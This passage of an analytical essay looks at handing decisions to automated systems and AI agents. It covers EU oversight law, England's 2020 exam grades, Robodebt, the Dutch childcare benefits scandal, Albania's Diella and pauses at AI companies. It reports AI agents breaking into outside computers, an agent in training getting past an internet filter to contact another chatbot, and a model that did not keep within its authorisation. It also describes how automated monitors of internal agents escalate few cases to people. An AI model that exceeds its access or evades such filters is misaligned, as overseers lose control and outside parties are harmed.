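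A company could try to get around a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each one without reviewing it. European data protection authorities have said that token review is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed off another way around the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

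Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

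These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers.

Under both laws, a signature alone doesn't count as oversight, which addresses part of Green's complaint. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes. Telling an official about automation bias may satisfy its wording without making her better at resisting that bias.

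### What a reviewer needs

An official who sees only the facts the machine has already used is like the experts Meehl studied, and will probably do worse than the machine. To do better, she needs information it lacks, such as a conversation with the claimant or a letter that didn't fit the form. She also needs to know roughly how the machine reached its result, or she can't tell whether it has already used the letter.

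Managers have to make it safe for the person overseeing a machine to disagree with it. If they ask her for a written explanation only when she overrides the machine, she will soon learn to approve its advice. They could instead examine a sample of her approvals as closely as her overrides, and make clear that following bad advice is also a mistake.

She needs to practise deciding without the machine and to find out whether she was right. Unaided work alone may not be enough. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, yet detection in those procedures was lower than before. An office could have her decide some claims before she sees the recommendation, and later tell her what an experienced colleague concluded after a full investigation.

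It could also test her, as airports test security staff by adding images of weapons to the X-ray screen. Suppose the office plants 50 wrong recommendations over a year and corrects each one before it affects a claimant. If she catches 40, her review is a substantial safeguard, but if she catches only 5, it is mostly a formality. The office could not learn this from a low override rate. Such tests would give Green the evidence he asks for.

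Reviewing a claim this way takes 20 minutes, so the office loses much of the saving it bought the software for. It would probably do better to review fewer claims properly than to give every claim a cursory check. The official who can read 21 files a day could review the refusals that claimants dispute, the cases with unusual facts and a random sample of the rest. The office should then tell everyone else that no person has looked at their claim.

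## Does competition force delegation, and can it be reversed?

The fourth step of the argument about optimisation is that a company that pays for careful review might lose customers to a rival that lets its machines run unchecked. The fifth is that control, once handed over, is hard to recover. Some evidence now exists on both steps. The evidence on competition comes from companies that began using machine agents very recently, and the evidence on recovery comes mostly from governments, which had no competitors.

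### What companies report about agents

The consultancy McKinsey asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 how their organisations use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents, meaning that it had gone beyond trials in at least one part of the business. That was up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

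Only 37% of respondents said that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. The previous year's figure was 39%, according to IT Brief Australia. All these figures are people's impressions of their own employers. McKinsey also earns fees by advising companies on AI, so it has a reason to report that agents are spreading, and perhaps also that most companies have yet to profit, since those companies might want advice.

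Agents may still be useful despite the flat figure. A company that started scaling them in March would hardly see the result in its accounts by May, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. About 6% of the sample attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant. In most business functions, this group was more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents. But the group had only 92 respondents, and a well-run company may both profit from AI and be quicker to try agents. Nearly three-quarters of the group had also redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest, so agents alone may not explain the difference.

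Most companies therefore seem to be acting on gains they expect. In 2025, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% said it had, yet 39% now expect it to in the coming year, and 60% expect to invest more. Imitation would produce much the same answers, because a manager who copies a competitor will also say she expects gains.

It matters which of these applies. In the earlier example of two haulage companies, each did better by handing over control, whatever its rival did, so neither could risk waiting. If the real gain is zero, a company that waits loses nothing, and one that has already handed over control can easily take it back, provided it still employs people who know the work. Most companies probably do, since two-thirds of respondents said AI had caused little or no change in staff numbers. About a fifth said running costs had made their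 organisation limit its use of AI, which it would not do if its survival depended on using more.

The survey is better evidence that companies are enthusiastic about delegating than that competition forces them to. To show that it does, researchers would have to find that companies which held back lost business to those that didn't, and they can't find that from a single year's answers.

### Inside an AI company

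Competition is probably fiercest among the companies that build AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

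The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Claude was rating its own share of the work. Generous ratings could inflate the 26%, though they are less likely to account for such a steep rise. The index measures who does the work, but doesn't show whether the research is better for it.

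Delegating one task can create pressure to delegate the next. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Machines now do much of the checking too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

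One flagged transcript in 2,000 therefore reaches a human reader. Most of the others may be trivial, so the ratio doesn't prove neglect. But if Anthropic's staff suspected that the monitor was missing something, they could not read 100,000 transcripts a week themselves. They would have to read a sample or use another machine to check the transcripts.

### England's exam grades

Governments have withdrawn automated systems before, and official inquiries have examined how. The quickest reversal took four days.

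In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the overall pattern of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, its model used the rankings but not the estimated grades. It predicted each school's spread of grades from the school's recent results, adjusted for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the grades in rank order.

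Suppose a school enters 25 pupils for chemistry. Their teachers think five deserve an A, but the school's past results predict only two. The first two pupils in the ranking get an A and the next three get a B, although nobody has looked at anything those three wrote.

Ofqual had a respectable reason for this. Universities and employers rely on grades meaning roughly the same from year to year, and teachers' grades would have put about 38% of A-level entries at A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. But when the A-level results came out on 13 August, the model had given 39% of entries a lower grade than teachers had. Strong pupils at schools with weak past results were especially likely to be marked down. Ofqual had relied on teachers' grades for very small classes, which are more common in private schools, and the share of top grades rose more in private schools than in state comprehensives.

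Pupils protested outside the education department, headteachers and MPs from the governing party complained, and lawyers prepared challenges. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. On 17 August the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. This did not undo all the effects of the original grades, because some courses had filled up and universities asked some applicants to wait a year. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, concluded in 2021 that it was always going to be extremely difficult for a model of this kind to win public confidence.

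### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, and ministers expected it to improve the budget by more than A$1 billion. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings while she was claiming. But the scheme spreads her annual income of A$20,800 evenly across the year, which gives A$800 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 (an invented rate), she appears to have been overpaid by A$350 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and is billed for A$4,550.

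Officials had made similar calculations before Robodebt, but they had usually then asked employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find the records themselves, which might be several years old and from an employer that had since closed. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its height the automated scheme sent about that many letters a week.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Claimants started a public campaign early in 2017. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his ruling or apply it to anyone else, and because such rulings were not published, other claimants had no way to learn of it. The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal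 Court with help from a legal aid body. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded the case.

The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$750 million from them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, a loss that no refund could reverse.

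### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority caused comparable harm with a stricter rule and a more sophisticated model. Parents received an advance towards the cost of childcare and had to pay a share themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority often reclaimed the entire advance. A family that received €10,000 and could document only €1,900 of its €2,000 share might have to repay all €10,000.

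The objective was to stop fraud, which had caused a political scandal in 2013. A risk model trained on past cases scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. But the model was used only to select people for investigation. Officials then applied the all-or-nothing rule and judges upheld it, so people made the most damaging decisions at every stage.

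Parents had complained for years. The lawyer Eva González Pérez fought for a group of them in Eindhoven. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority, and Sandra Palmen, one of its own legal advisers, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate these parents. Her superiors ignored the advice. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists published what they found. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law.

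*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised to pay each wronged family at least €30,000 and cancel many debts. By 2025 officials had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, but many were still waiting for full compensation. Some had lost their homes or marriages, and some children had gone into care.

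### Why one reversal took days and the others took years

| | Exam grades | Robodebt | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people learned of the harm | All on one morning | One letter at a time | One letter at a time |
| Whom it harmed | Families of every class | People who had claimed benefits | Parents on benefits, often from migrant families |
| What they had to show | Teachers had already supplied another grade | Old payslips | Complete proof of payment |
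| What the government would lose by stopping | Comparable grades | Savings already in the budget | A tough policy on fraud |
| Time from first complaints to withdrawal | Four days | About three years | Many years |

Automated decisions were easier to challenge when people could see that others were affected too. Every A-level pupil could compare the model's grade with what teachers expected, and newspapers had a national figure by lunchtime. A Robodebt claimant saw only her own letter, and might well conclude that she had made a mistake. Farrell and Fourcade argued that people struggle to organise around a category nobody has told them about. In both benefit systems, victims gained strength only when campaigners and lawyers put them in touch with each other, which supports this argument.

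The families of A-level pupils also included many whom ministers could not safely ignore. The reversal helped pupils at weaker schools too, whom the exam algorithm had harmed most, but they shared a grievance with pupils whose parents knew an MP or a barrister. People on benefits had few allies of that kind, and press coverage of fraud had made the public suspicious of them.

The burden of proof mattered at least as much. Ofqual had collected the teachers' grades in June, so a complete alternative was available, and the government had to explain why it was not using it. In Australia and the Netherlands, the debt stood until the individual disproved it. Officials could read silence as an admission, and each person who gave up and paid made the scheme look more accurate.

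These governments delegated because they wanted stable grades, savings and less fraud, not because a competitor forced them to. Delegation can therefore start without competition, and a lack of competition doesn't make it easy to undo. This weakens the link between the fourth and fifth steps of the argument, but gives little reason to worry less about the fifth.

All three systems also predate the machine agents of 2026. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for a spreadsheet, and this eventually helped its victims, because every disputed debt rested on the same rule and a single test case could bring down the scheme. If an agent reached each decision by a different route, one claimant's victory might be of little use to the next. However, an agent can log every step, and such a log would have helped investigators of the Dutch scandal.

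### What Albania's AI minister has decided

Albania's government seems the most likely to have handed decisions to a current AI system. When Prime Minister Edi Rama named the system Diella a minister in September 2025, he said it would manage and award all public contracts and make tenders "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* distinguishes Diella from earlier AI candidates and councillors, which were supposed to propose policies or gauge what voters wanted.

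Published reports do not show that Diella has decided any tenders. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, and DW found it still there after its appointment, giving users simple answers. A year after the appointment, Reida Kashta, the head of the public procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that her colleagues had barely finished writing the technical specifications.

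According to the same article, Diella also has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who that should be. The actress who lent Diella her face and voice is suing, because she had agreed to portray an assistant and not a minister.

Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. IntelliNews's *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. ABC Color adds that there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this. Still, the case illustrates a weakness in the claim that a formula can't favour relatives, since the people who maintain the software may have relatives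 to favour.

In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement. Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a report for the public broadcaster, names "Minister Diella" as the presenter in its headline. In the government's more modest account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, Rama says that work on the new electronic system is about to begin and that Diella is being prepared for it. Diella is to collect the papers a bidder needs from more than 40 public registers, and to oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. The agency says that people will still make the decisions. According to the agency's undated *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by the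 following autumn.

Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that, contrary to the original idea, the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen, and losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand. This is a large and sensible retreat from having a machine award every contract, and it came before anyone had delegated anything, when retreating is easiest.

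Rama's statistics cast doubt on how much a machine was needed. He says that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If he is right, officials and new laws achieved this reduction before Diella had any part in tenders. The measure also misses some rigged tenders, because a rigged tender with two bidders counts as competitive.

Other governments have been more cautious, at least in what they have announced. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff optional agent tools to help with reviews, inspections and meetings. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on its website. Neither arrangement gives an agent formal power to refuse anyone anything.

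An American trial called WISeR comes closer, although its software need not be an agent. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, should cover certain treatments. A clinician must make each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. If the clinicians are hurried, the arrangement could combine Robodebt's objective with the weak review that Green criticised. Patients who are refused would at least have a doctor on their side who knows how to appeal.

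### When the AI companies stopped

AI companies are a better test of whether competitors can stop delegating, because they have powerful agents and powerful rivals. Their conduct in 2026 gives evidence for both answers.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had gone further than most companies in promising to resist competitive pressure, yet this change is almost exactly what the fourth step of the argument describes.

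Yet both leading companies paused some work that summer, after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

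These decisions cost money, so competition does not make stopping impossible. But the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, each followed an embarrassing failure, and the companies could go on selling the models they had already released. A pause also costs less when the main rival has just had a similar accident. A stronger test of the argument would be one company stopping for a year while the others carried on.

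The companies seem unsure that they could slow down alone. In June Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development worldwide. OpenAI says it would slow or stop development or deployment if continuing posed an unacceptable risk, but also that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wanted government regulation to support a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves, and President Trump rejected new rules.

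In all these cases the company that ran the agents also decided whether the problems were serious enough to stop them. Ofqual had millions of pupils and parents to tell it that it was wrong, but no comparable public sees the work of an AI company's internal agents, so outsiders depend on what the company discloses. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several other organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own staff. That would help outsiders see what the agents do, but an evaluator who sees a danger may still have no power to order a halt.

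### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to bodies that know more than they do, and they have developed rules for it. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2025) looks for guidance in American administrative law, which governs public agencies. An agency knows more about its field than Congress or the courts do and may drift from the purpose they gave it, and a machine agent may likewise know more than the people who delegate to it and drift from their purpose. Caputo discusses only the use of AI to help govern AI, but the problem is general.

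He draws five lessons:

1. People can balance competence against control. If legislators interfere in everything, they lose the benefit of expertise, and if they never interfere, the agency may set its own goals.
2. They should delegate for limited, stated purposes. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must speak very clearly if it wants to hand over a question of major importance. Some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might have to stay with people or under their close direction.
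3. Procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who can't tell whether a chemical is safe can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons.
4. The public should take part. People affected by a rule can object to it beforehand, and they often know something the agency doesn't.
5. Relying on somebody more expert is not always a mistake, since Congress could not do all its agencies' work itself.

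Caputo applies these to three decisions at AI companies. An AI system could propose the level of capability at which a model needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. It could decide how to divide the teams that look for flaws in new models, as long as it explained its choices and a person approved any very large shift. It could also allocate computing power among users. If access to computing became essential to ordinary life, users might need enforceable rights, as recipients of public benefits have.

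In practice, his second lesson has been less strict than it sounds. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for lacking an intelligible principle only in 1935, and it has accepted some very vague principles since. The instruction "raise the clinic's score" is intelligible but still a poor one to give an agent. To be useful here, the principle would also have to state the purpose behind the score.

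The third lesson is harder to apply to AI. A court can question officials under oath and read their emails. A language model can produce fluent reasons for a decision it reached another way, so a rule requiring reasons might be easy to satisfy and prove little. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings and monitoring of their written reasoning could eventually reveal more about an AI system's motives than courts learn about an official's. The logs from the Hugging Face attack offer some support for this, as long as agents don't learn to hide their reasons. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit every problem in AI governance.

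Good rules are not enough. Australia and the Netherlands both had administrative law, tribunals and an ombudsman throughout. Australia's Robodebt scheme was illegal from its first day, but the government did not admit this until a court case forced it to, more than four years later. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court contributed to the harm. The rules helped only when someone with a lawyer could reach a judge willing to apply them to everyone.

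Caputo doesn't discuss how to take a delegation back. Administrative law already has ways to do this: a legislature can amend or repeal the statute, and a court can set a decision aside. The three public systems suggest that a government using machine agents would need other safeguards too. It could give an agent authority for two years at a time, so that officials had to justify renewing it, rather than victims having to argue for repeal. It could suspend a disputed debt until a person had checked it. It could also keep records good enough to find everyone affected by a faulty rule, since the Dutch authorities spent years working out whom they had harmed.

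Reversing delegation would also require people who could take over the work immediately. Ofqual could switch to the teachers' grades in four days because the teachers had already done the grading. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and lets agents decide them all, but keeps enough trained staff to decide 100 a day by hand. If a court stops the agents, the staff can handle the 100 most urgent claims each day while the office recruits, although the backlog will reach 9,000 after ten working days. Without those staff, nobody gets paid, and ministers will be under great pressure to switch the agents back on. Keeping the staff costs money even in years when they aren't needed, so an office with a savings target will be tempted to let them go.
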